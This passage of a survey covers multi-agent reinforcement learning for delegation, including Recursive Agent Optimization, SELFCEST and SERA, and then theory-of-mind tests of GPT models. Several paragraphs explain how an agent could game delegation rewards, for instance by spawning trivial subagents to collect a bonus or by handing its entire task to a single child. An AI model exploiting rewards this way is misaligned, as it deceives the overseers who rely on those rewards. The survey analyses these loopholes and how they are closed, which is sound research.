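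Moonshot has kept delegation. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a later version of the help page, offers a "K3 Swarm" and still attributes the system to parallel-agent RL. In one example, K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. This kind of work has many separate pieces, so running them in parallel saves time even if one context window could hold everything.

### Four small agents that learned to share numbers

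K2.5's subagents report only to an orchestrator, an arrangement that suits current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with clear requests and replies, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

In November 2026, engineers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published an experiment in which four agents learned to cooperate as equals. All ran on the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Each agent had its own context and received a private whole number from 1 to 99. The team succeeded if any member submitted a sorted list of all four numbers, so the agents had to share them. As 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026) reports, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over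 75 training updates, while the tokens generated per attempt fell by 37.4%. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not seen in training. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) puts the cost of repeating the experiment at about $50.

The team had some of this ability before training, and RL mainly made its rare successes common, as in many of the tool-use experiments. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a summary by a Japanese news site, the untrained team solved 37.5% of the problems when it had eight attempts at each, and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. The trained team needed one attempt and about 8,000 tokens.

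The task and the method come from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, whose own version reached 93%. They gave the whole team one reward, which is 0 if the team fails and otherwise

R = 1 − 0.25 × (share of the token allowance used).

A team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875. Teams get no separate bonus for messages. For each problem, the RL compares eight separate teams instead of eight single attempts, and every token generated by a team's members gets that team's weight.

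Moonshot avoided this kind of shared credit by freezing its subagents. A silent agent on a winning team gets as much credit as its teammates, but silent agents turn up more often on losing teams, so silence becomes less likely over many comparisons. Four agents with a short task can learn from a signal this rough. The signal would be much noisier with dozens of subagents that each take up to 100 steps, so the result doesn't show that Moonshot's precaution was unnecessary.

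At first, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. Later, the agents switched to broadcasting to everyone, often more than once. By the end, each agent broadcast only once in about 80% of the teams, and almost every agent sent its number before reading its inbox. Early in training, the few teams that already communicated this way succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than those using direct messages, which explains why RL favoured this approach.

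This sharing can more plausibly be called emergent than K2.5's delegation, because the reward depended only on the answer and the number of tokens. But the task required sharing, and the prompt explained the requirements and showed an example broadcast, so the agents learned through training only how to share efficiently.

The team reward was essential. When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent only for submitting a correct list itself, the success rate reached only 13%. An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates, so each agent did better by waiting for the others to send first, and many stopped sending altogether.

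A second experiment is closer to the work K2.5 delegates, because any agent could do the task alone. Slightly larger agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, searched a branching maze for an exit and could tell each other which branches they had tried. Turning off messages lowered the success rate of four agents by 19 percentage points. Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven points. Both groups had matched training and the same token allowance per agent, which makes this a fairer comparison than any that Moonshot reports for K2.5. With four agents, the advantage over independent ones was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without supervised fine-tuning on examples first, communicating agents had no significant advantage.

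The number-sharing teams also had trouble at larger sizes. Teams trained with four members still did better than the alternatives when expanded to as many as twelve, but every method struggled with sixteen. If each teammate's number reaches an agent with a probability of 0.95, that agent gets the complete list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. An orchestrator with a hundred subagents also has to collect all their replies, but it can check which ones are missing and send a subagent to look again.

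## Recursive Agent Optimization, training a model to delegate to copies of itself

Kimi K2.5's subagents ran on frozen checkpoints and could not start subagents of their own. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, May 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, introduced a method with neither restriction. The method uses RL to train one set of weights for every position in a tree of agents, from the root that receives the user's task down to the deepest subagents.

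Models that haven't been trained for recursion often handle it badly. When Wang asked DeepSeek v3.2 to find a fact hidden in a long text, recursion cut its accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The model kept starting sub-calls it didn't need. Wang concluded that developers would have to train models for recursion.

### The tree and its reward

Each agent alternates brief written reasoning with Python code, much as in the scaffold of *Recursive Language Models*. It can call `launch_subagent` to give a goal in ordinary language to a new run of the same model, which can delegate in turn, down to a set depth. In a crafting game, for example, the first agent might need a machine made of a frame and a motor. It can delegate the motor to a subagent, which finds that the motor needs a coil and delegates the coil to a subagent of its own. An agent can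 start several subagents at once, or wait for one result before starting the next.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, the project page for the paper, give the reward for an agent with task X and rollout τ as

R(X, τ) = s(X, τ) + λ · (average of s over the agent's direct children).

Here s is the score for an agent's own task, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. If λ is 0.4 and two of a parent's three children succeed, the parent scores 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27, when it succeeds and about 0.27 when it fails. A parent that succeeds without delegating scores 1.

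Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the success rate, so an agent gains nothing by starting more children purely for the bonus. If the bonus were instead 0.4 for every successful child, an agent could ignore its own task, start ten children on sums like two plus two, and score 4.0, four times as much as an agent that did the work itself.

The rate caps the bonus at 0.4 however many children there are, but the same trick still works to some extent. An agent can get the whole bonus by starting one trivial child, and an agent whose only child has failed can raise its bonus from 0 to 0.36 by starting nine trivial ones.

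Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three main test beds, the one with long transcripts. In the other two, they set λ to zero, so delegating increased the model's reward only if it led to more successes. They could leave the bonus out on the crafting tasks because the untrained model already solved a few by delegating, so RL had some successful delegation to reinforce.

A program checked the crafting subtasks. For transcripts and web research, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each subagent had succeeded. In web research, it was instructed to fail an agent that delegated nearly its whole task without doing useful work, even if the final answer was right.

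### Credit for each agent

The model attempts each training task eight times, and each attempt produces its own tree of agents. The method judges whether an agent did well by subtracting a baseline from its reward. The baseline is the average score of the root agents in the other trees. The table shows this calculation for four trees without a bonus, two in which the root agent succeeded and two in which it failed.

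| Tree | Baseline | Weight of root | Weight of a successful child | Weight of a failed child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root succeeded | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Root failed | 0.67 | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 |

A child that succeeds therefore gets a positive weight even if its root fails. Moonshot had frozen K2.5's subagents partly because a single score for the whole task couldn't show whether each subagent had succeeded. The model can also learn from tasks that are still too hard for it. If every root fails, the baseline is zero and each successful child gets a weight of +1, whereas comparing only the roots would teach the model nothing.

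Each child is compared with the roots of other trees rather than with other attempts at the same subtask, because the agents invent their subtasks as they go and two trees may have none in common. Gandhi and colleagues prove that this doesn't bias the update, since the baseline can't depend on anything that happened in the agent's own tree. The comparison is rough, though, because subtasks are usually easier than the whole task. On a task that roots rarely complete, nearly every successful child looks excellent.

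The lower levels of a tree can also outweigh the upper ones in training. With one root, four children and sixteen grandchildren, the grandchildren supply 16 of the 21 rollouts, or 76%, while the root supplies under 5%. The model would mostly practise small jobs and rarely practise dividing large ones. Gandhi and colleagues weight each rollout by the inverse of the number of rollouts at its depth, which in this example gives each level a third of the update. Training on the crafting tasks went worse without this weighting. It also went worse when every subagent received the root's score instead of its own.

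### Recipes deeper than any in training

TextCraft-Synth, the crafting test, generates recipes whose ingredients must also be crafted. Medium tasks have four to six layers of recipes, and hard ones have seven to nine. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medium tasks only, once as a single agent and once as a recursive one. They did this with an 8,000-token context window and again with ample context (40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in the test).

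| Difficulty | Single agent, 8,000 tokens | Recursive, 8,000 tokens | Single agent, ample context | Recursive, ample context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

The single agent scored 0% with a small window largely because it lacked room. The baselines that Gandhi and colleagues describe don't include a single agent that condenses its history, which accounted for most of K2.5's apparent gain from subagents on BrowseComp. The gap between 88% and 20% is better evidence that delegation helps, because the single agent had plenty of context in that comparison. Extra attempts didn't close the gap. When Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 tries at each hard task and counted any success, it reached 48%, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

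*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible explanation. It compares models that read a whole chain of reasoning with models that solve each subproblem in an isolated context. On problems like those in training, the models that read the whole chain caught up once they had enough data. On somewhat longer problems their accuracy collapsed, while the models using isolated contexts stayed accurate.

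A model that sees the whole context can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer throughout training, whereas an isolated context hides that value. Yang and colleagues worked at small scale, and their result may not explain why the crafting agents generalised. Zhang and colleagues point out that Gandhi and colleagues did not study what caused their agents to generalise.

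### Long transcripts and web research

OOLONG-Real has questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, such as which spells the players cast. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens. Its context window was 32,000 tokens, the most their training service allowed. On 650 test questions, with transcripts averaging from 55,000 to 175,000 tokens, the recursive agent scored 0.320 out of 1 and the single agent 0.203. Using the answer key to pick the single agent's best answer from 25 attempts raised its score to only 0.291.

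During training, the single agent could never fit a whole transcript into its window, so it learned to search for keywords with code. It kept searching in the test, even though both agents then had windows of 256,000 tokens, enough for nearly any of these transcripts. A single agent that had learned to read the whole text might have done much better. Still, the result shows that delegation lets a model practise careful reading on texts too long for its training window, which is useful when long windows are expensive to train.

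For web research, Gandhi and colleagues used DeepDive, whose questions need a chain of searches, each depending on the last. One question describes a legend about a sultan and a mysterious woman on a mountain, and asks when a film of the legend came out. After 75 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter recursive agent answered 20 of 50 unseen questions (40%), while the single agent answered 12 (24%). If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in ten.

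The table compares costs on tasks that both agents solved, or on which both earned some credit in the case of the transcripts.

| Test bed | Time, single | Time, recursive | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting tasks | 180 s | 73 s | 8.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Transcripts | 13 s | 175 s | 15,000 | 325,000 |
| Web research | 13 s | 233 s | 20,000 | 561,000 |

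On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent was 2.5 times as fast as the single agent, though it took nearly three times as many steps. Across the crafting tests, 84% of subagents ran at the same time as others. The saving in tokens is smaller than it looks, because nearly all of the single agent's 8.6 million tokens came from rereading its own history, which takes little compute if the server stores it. The recursive agents generated 72,000 tokens of new text, compared with the single agent's 26,000.

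In web research, each search had to wait for the one before, and only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel. The recursive agent therefore took 18 times as long as a single agent and used 28 times as many tokens. Gandhi and colleagues compare the recursive agent with repeated attempts by a single agent on crafting and transcripts but not on web research, where a single agent with the same budget could have tried each question many times.

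Delegation also gave no lasting advantage on the easy task of finding the one email that answers a question. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### What appeared during training

Between about steps 40 and 80 of training on the transcripts, the recursive agent's score fell as the root began printing the whole input, which overflowed its context window. The root then went back to splitting the text and giving the pieces to subagents, and the score recovered. Anyone who had tested only a checkpoint from the period of low scores would have seriously underestimated what the training could achieve.

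The trained agents also varied the depth of their delegation trees. On crafting tasks, depth rose with the number of layers in the recipe. Gandhi and colleagues limited depth to 6 in training but allowed 12 in the test, where the agent went past 6 on hard tasks. On the transcript tasks, nearly all successful runs stopped at depth 1. In web research, the average maximum depth was 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4, the limit, on questions that only the recursive agent solved.

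Gandhi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned how much delegation each task needs. But they had already told the model part of this in its instructions. The crafting prompt "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and mentioned that subagents could delegate further. A function for looking up recipes also returned the number of layers below each item. Each agent had only 25 steps, so one agent could hardly finish a deep recipe alone.

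For the transcripts, the researchers instructed the agent to split the text into pieces of about 32,000 characters and not to use subagents for anything shorter. An agent that follows these instructions will produce a tree of depth 1. The researchers also forbade keyword searches and instructed the judge to fail any subagent that relied on them. They therefore asked for careful reading and rewarded it directly.

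The extra depth on hard crafting tasks is the most convincing of these behaviours, since no training example went that deep. But the agent makes the same decision at every level, whether to craft an item or delegate it, so an agent that decides well at depth 3 can do so again at depth 8.

### Clones with one shared reward

Three months before Gandhi and colleagues' paper, *General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to start copies of itself. In its method, SELFCEST, a root instance gives jobs to clones, and the whole team shares one reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus penalties for long outputs.

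A clone that does its own part correctly can therefore receive a negative weight because of another agent's mistake. In one arithmetic problem, the root divided a long expression among eight clones, and the last one got the final sum wrong, so all eight received negative weights. This did little harm because the other three attempts at the problem had succeeded with nearly the same division of work, and the positive weights on their similar clones partly cancelled the negative ones.

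Clones that broke down completely were a greater danger. Li and colleagues excluded from training any clone that failed to return a readable answer. Of eight training runs without this rule, five ended with a worse model than they started with, and the other three were badly unstable. They also tried giving credit only to clones whose answers appeared in the root's reasoning. The best accuracy with that rule was 40%, compared with 86% without it, because the root sometimes wrote the same text by coincidence.

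Early in two of the runs, the root started as many clones as it could. For an expression with five operations, it might give one clone the first step, another the first two steps, and so on up to the whole expression. This behavior disappeared later in training, as penalties for long clone outputs began to matter.

Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 68% to 83%, with 16% fewer tokens. On AIME competition problems it stayed at 47%, though the trained model used less than half as many tokens. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that draw on several documents, accuracy rose from 35% to 51%, but Li and colleagues forced the model to use clones to fetch documents there.

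*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between shared and separate rewards. A judge given the correct answer labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The team's result then can't give a helpful report a negative weight or a harmful one a positive weight. On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over fully shared credit and reduced critical steps, the measure Moonshot used for K2.5, by 24.5%.

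| Method | Good subagent, failed team | Bad subagent, successful team |
|---|---|---|
| SELFCEST | Made less likely | Made more likely, unless its answer was unreadable |
| Wu and colleagues | Left alone | Left alone |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Usually made more likely | Usually made less likely |

Recursive Agent Optimization gives the most information about each subagent, but it needs a judge to assess every subtask. If the judge is wrong or easy to fool, the model learns from incorrect assessments.

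### Agents that write their own marking schemes

Running a judge at every node takes a lot of compute, and a pass-or-fail score can't separate good work from work that barely succeeds. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that moves most of the judging into the model itself. In this system, called SERA, a parent writes a short list of weighted criteria for success before it starts a child. When the child has finished, another run of the same model scores the work against that list, and the score becomes the child's reward.

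A model that marks its own work could learn to write criteria that are easy to meet. SERA therefore trains the marking separately, on outside verdicts. The system copies the state of the game at the moment of delegation and makes eight attempts at the same subtask, which a program or a judge then checks. For each pair of a success and a failure, the penalty is

max(0, δ − s_success + s_failure),

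where s_success and s_failure are the model's own scores for the two attempts and δ is the required gap. With an invented gap of 0.2, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 bring no penalty, while scores of 0.7 and 0.6 bring a penalty of 0.1. The marking scheme earns nothing for being generous, because only the difference counts.

A third reward is for dividing the work. If the whole task succeeds and the finished tree has ten leaves (agents with no children), a delegation that led to four of them earns 0.4. Under this formula, a parent that hands its entire task to a single child earns the full 1.0 without dividing anything. Gandhi and colleagues had told their web-research judge to fail agents that did this.

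The SERA paper also reran Recursive Agent Optimization on TextCraft-Synth with an added difficulty level and on its own cooking game, in which agents share tools and ingredients. All rows use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Crafting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Untrained, able to delegate | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Best single agent after RL | 33.1% | 39.3% |
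| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| SERA, marking not trained, no reward for division | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| SERA, no reward for division | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The rerun supports Gandhi and colleagues' main result. Letting the model delegate added only three or four points before training, whereas recursive RL reached twice the best single agent's score on crafting. The margin was smaller in the cooking game, where one agent can have to wait while another uses the only knife.

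Most of SERA's further gain in cooking came from training the model to grade its own subtasks. The reward for dividing work added another 4.8 points in cooking but nothing in crafting, where subtasks are largely independent. SERA also cut calls to the outside judge in cooking from about 148,000 to 36,000. But the repeated attempts and the grading lengthened training from 13 hours to 24. SERA has been tested on only this one small model, in two artificial games.

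### Whether delegation carries over to new kinds of task

Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each test bed. Their agents went on to harder recipes and longer transcripts, but none moved from crafting to research, and they list transfer between domains as future work. In most of their tasks, a subtask is a smaller version of the whole task. The subtasks in a software project vary more, since one subagent might look for the cause of a fault while another writes tests.

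Li and colleagues have a little evidence that practice on one kind of problem can help a model delegate on another. Their model scored 47% on AIME before training. It scored 39% after seven passes through past AIME problems alone, and 47% after training on a mixture that included their arithmetic problems. They concluded that arithmetic had helped it learn to delegate, although the mixture only avoided a loss and saved tokens, without improving accuracy.

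Zhang and colleagues tested transfer more directly in November 2026, although they trained only the root and gave no delegation bonus. Training on one task carried over well to another that needed the same plan. For instance, a model trained to find texts in a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, since both tasks consist of giving many documents to sub-calls and ranking the results.

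Results were weaker on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share a plan with the training tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. An older 30-billion-parameter model gained more, from 15.3 to 22.3, but it went from delegating in 49.5% of its runs to 35.8% as it learned to rely more on ordinary code. Its new average was about the same as the 22.6 it scored without a scaffold.

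In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues joined four such tasks into a chain, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. They tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B that they had already fine-tuned to solve many of these tasks individually. It completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through them in one context. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but fine-tuning on examples of that strategy raised it to 77.5%. The same examples lowered the score of the original Qwen3.8-27B, which could not reliably solve the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

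## The claim that GPT models had acquired theory of mind, and the tests that followed

Tool use and delegation came largely from deliberate training, or from scaffolds that encouraged them. Theory of mind is more likely to be a by-product of learning to predict text, because a model that tracks who knows what can better predict the many texts about mistaken people. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) suggested that the ability had already arisen this way. Davinci-003, then the newest GPT-3 model, solved 93% of the paper's false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children would. Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, saw no sign that OpenAI had built the ability in on purpose.

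### Forty tasks and sixteen answers

In half of Kosinski's 40 tasks, as in the story of Maya and her keys, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. The other half involve a container with a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. The model has to complete sentences about the story. Some check that it has followed the facts, such as what Sam will see when she opens the bag (popcorn). Others test whether it can tell what Sam believes is inside before she opens it (chocolate).

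In the preprint, the model completed three sentences about each story and three about a version with the contents and the label swapped, and it had to get all six right. Kosinski also shuffled the words of one story of each kind 10,000 times. Davinci-003 gave the right pattern of answers to the shuffled stories less often than random guessing would, so it wasn't relying only on word frequency.

Because the character was mistaken in every story, a model could still answer all the belief questions correctly by naming whatever was on the label, or the object's first location. On reviewers' recommendations, Kosinski rewrote the stories and added three controls to each, in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin calls to tell her about the popcorn and she believes it. With the swapped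 versions, each task had eight scenarios and sixteen sentences to complete, and a model failed the whole task if it got one wrong. The final version appeared in the journal PNAS as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). The first column of scores below comes from Kosinski's March 2023 version of the preprint.

| Model | Original stories | Rewritten stories | Rewritten stories with controls |
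|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (2020) | about 40% | – | 0% |
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | – | 5% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | – | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | – | 75% |

Six other models, including GPT-2 and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, solved none of the final tasks. GPT-4 solved 90% of the misleading-container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks.

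Kosinski noted in the manuscript's change log that scores had dropped but "the results and the conclusions remain the same". That is fair for GPT-4, but the first preprint's claim rested on davinci-003, whose score fell 30 points after the rewriting and another 40 after the controls, ending up below the average for three-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still gives the old figure of 93% for davinci-003.

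The final scoring rule is also all-or-nothing, like the arithmetic scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, so it can make steady progress look abrupt. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of individual answers right will solve 19% of the tasks, and one that gets 98% right will solve 72%. That increase is roughly the same as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

The comparisons with children are loose too. A score of 70% matched seven-year-olds in the first version of the preprint and six-year-olds in the March version. Researchers also tend to score children more leniently, as Kosinski points out, so GPT-4's 75% may have been harder to reach than a six-year-old's 75%.

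### The transparent bag

Within weeks of the preprint, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman altered two of its stories in eight ways and gave them to davinci-003. In the best-known alteration, from his paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam finds the bag and reads the label as before, but she should now believe that the bag contains popcorn, since she can see it. Davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

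Making the bag transparent, like letting Maya watch through the window, tests whether a model infers a character's belief from what the character can see or follows the familiar plot. Both kinds of model answer "chocolate" for an opaque bag, but only one that follows the plot does so for a transparent bag.

The result was less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, davinci-003 preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here as well, but later found that an accidental double space in the story had made the model prefer "chocolate". An answer that depends on an extra space is hardly a sign of robust reasoning, but it also shows that a single prompt is weak evidence either way.

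The other seven alterations produced similar errors:

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| A cat moves between two transparent containers | the old container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | the old container | 97% |
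| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | the old container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | the old container | 99% |

The last one is perhaps the most telling, because it needs no knowledge of glass or plastic. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model predicted that he would think it was in the basket. (When asked where Mark would look, it was nearly undecided, at 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.)

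Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers, and should not be considered 99% of the way to learning multiplication.

In later versions of the paper, Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures doesn't show how often a model fails. But Ullman's argument didn't depend on a failure rate, and Kosinski's own controls soon showed that davinci-003 failed most of the time. Kosinski's better objection was that a model may fail the transparent bag task because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a child may fail a question on an intelligence test because they have never heard of a regatta.

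There is some evidence for this. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent stories step by step to find out where models go wrong. The models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This only partly excuses the failures, since working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. But it does explain how GPT-4 could pass Kosinski's controls and still have trouble with Ullman's stories. The control states that Sam "opens the bag and looks inside", whereas with the transparent bag the model has to infer that she has seen the popcorn.

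### Altered stories for fifteen models

Ullman's examples were few and covered one model. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, ran 15 models on six sets of questions about social situations. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's hints.) For one of the sets, they applied Ullman's changes to many more of Kosinski's stories. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 did worse than a much older model on three of the four changes:

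| Version of the story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | – | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | – | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Objects on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

If the altered stories were simply hard, a better model should have done at least as well as the older one, and guessing between two answers would not produce a score of zero. GPT-4 seems to have answered according to the familiar plot despite the detail that changes it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People seldom write down the obvious, and a story in which a character finds an object where she can see it is dull, so training on text teaches a model to predict surprises. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as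 relevant, including a label that nobody can read.

These percentages come from only 73 examples across five kinds of story. Each prompt also began with a worked example from ToMi, another set of stories about moved objects, which may have biased the models toward answers in which a character is mistaken. The models had to pick an answer immediately. Shapira and colleagues thought GPT-4 might do better if it reasoned step by step first, but warned that a prompt can also reveal the structure of the task.

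Results on the other sets varied widely. One model reached 96% on a set about the motives of moving triangles and circles. GPT-4 scored 27% on a set about faux pas (remarks that offend someone by accident), less than a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Models tended to score best on the oldest sets. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some theory of mind, but that it was not robust, and that Kosinski had generalised too far from 40 tasks of one kind.

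### The faux pas that GPT-4 would not commit to

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the same tests to people and models, which neither Kosinski nor Ullman had done. They tested 1,907 people, 250 of whom took the main set of five tests. They gave each test 15 times to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The five tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints (such as remarking on the heat to get someone to open a window), faux pas, and "strange stories" about situations such as misdirection.

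| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | same as people | same as people | same as people |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange stories | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

The people and all three models made almost no mistakes on the false-belief test. GPT-4's advantage was clear on the strange stories but barely statistically significant on irony and hints. Oddly, the weakest model outscored the people and the other two models on the faux pas test.

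In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will buy new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

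Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer what Lisa knew, it might infer several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely answer but be too cautious to commit to it. They then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, which supports the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved, but missed about 9% of the items. The researchers suspect that the caution comes from OpenAI's training against made-up claims. If so, that training hid an ability that GPT-4 had gained from other training.

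But the expected answer was still always the same, so a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would get everything right. In a further test with 900 people, Strachan and colleagues wrote three versions of each story: one in which the speaker probably didn't know, one in which they probably did, and a neutral one. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction between versions, as people's did, and 42 of its 90 responses to the neutral version were unsure. LLaMA2 answered the neutral and "probably did know" versions much alike. Its near-perfect score on the original test had come at least partly from a bias toward answering that people don't know things.

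Shapira and colleagues' low faux pas score for GPT-4 may partly reflect the same caution. The follow-up tests suggest roughly the reverse of the first scores, which made it look as if LLaMA2 understood faux pas and GPT-4 did not.

Strachan and colleagues also gave Ullman-style alterations of the false-belief stories to the models and to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed half of the alterations. This weakens Ullman's case considerably, because the changes were supposed to be trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. People, too, may follow the familiar plot or not stop to think about what a transparent box implies. GPT-4's scores of zero are still poor, but a fair test has to compare a model with how people actually perform.

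### Beliefs about beliefs

The false-belief tasks involve one character's belief about an object. Adults can also follow what psychologists call third-order statements, which nest three mental states, such as "Ana thinks that Ben believes that Carl wants to leave". Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested orders two to six. They wrote seven short stories and 140 true-or-false statements, half about mental states and half about facts. They gave one statement to each of 29,259 people in the UK and all 140 to each of five models.

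| Correct answers | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | All orders | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 96% | 93% | 82% | 98% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 93% | 89% | 94% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 95% | 79% | 77% | 71% | 84% | 94% |
| PaLM | 64% | 55% | 59% | 61% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 52% | 57% | 59% | 41% | 52% | 63% |

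The fifth model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so got half the statements right.

Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct for people if a majority of roughly 50 people judged it correctly, so the human scores are not those of a typical adult. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. GPT-4's overall result is therefore more impressive than a tie with the average adult would be.

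The claim that GPT-4 exceeds adults at order six is weaker. It rests on 14 statements, each presented in four ways, and the difference between GPT-4's 93% and adults' 82% was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis, although adults' lead at order five was. Neither adults' nor GPT-4's scores fall steadily as the statements get more complex, so some of the variation may come from the particular statements.

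Flan-PaLM differs from PaLM only in being fine-tuned on instructions. Street and colleagues suggest that size creates a potential for theory of mind, which fine-tuning brings out. But PaLM got only 60% of the factual statements right, and it answered "true" 73% of the time when that option came first and 47% when it came second. It evidently had trouble with the true-or-false format, so the test can't measure how much it understood about the characters. The gap between PaLM's 59% and Flan-PaLM's 84% is good evidence that fine-tuning made PaLM able to take the test, but we can't infer much from it about when theory of mind appeared.

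In a 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues concluded that the best models had "a generalised capacity for ToM". In the published version, they dropped this claim from the abstract and noted that true-or-false judgements may not carry over to conversation.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

According to Kosinski's preprint, either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or children may also be able to pass without it, in which case decades of research would need re-examination. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that one can trust a test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because there are other reasons to think that children and machines work differently.

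*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) develops this point with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be just as useful for animals.

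On their account, people who say that a model has theory of mind can mean any of three increasingly strong claims:

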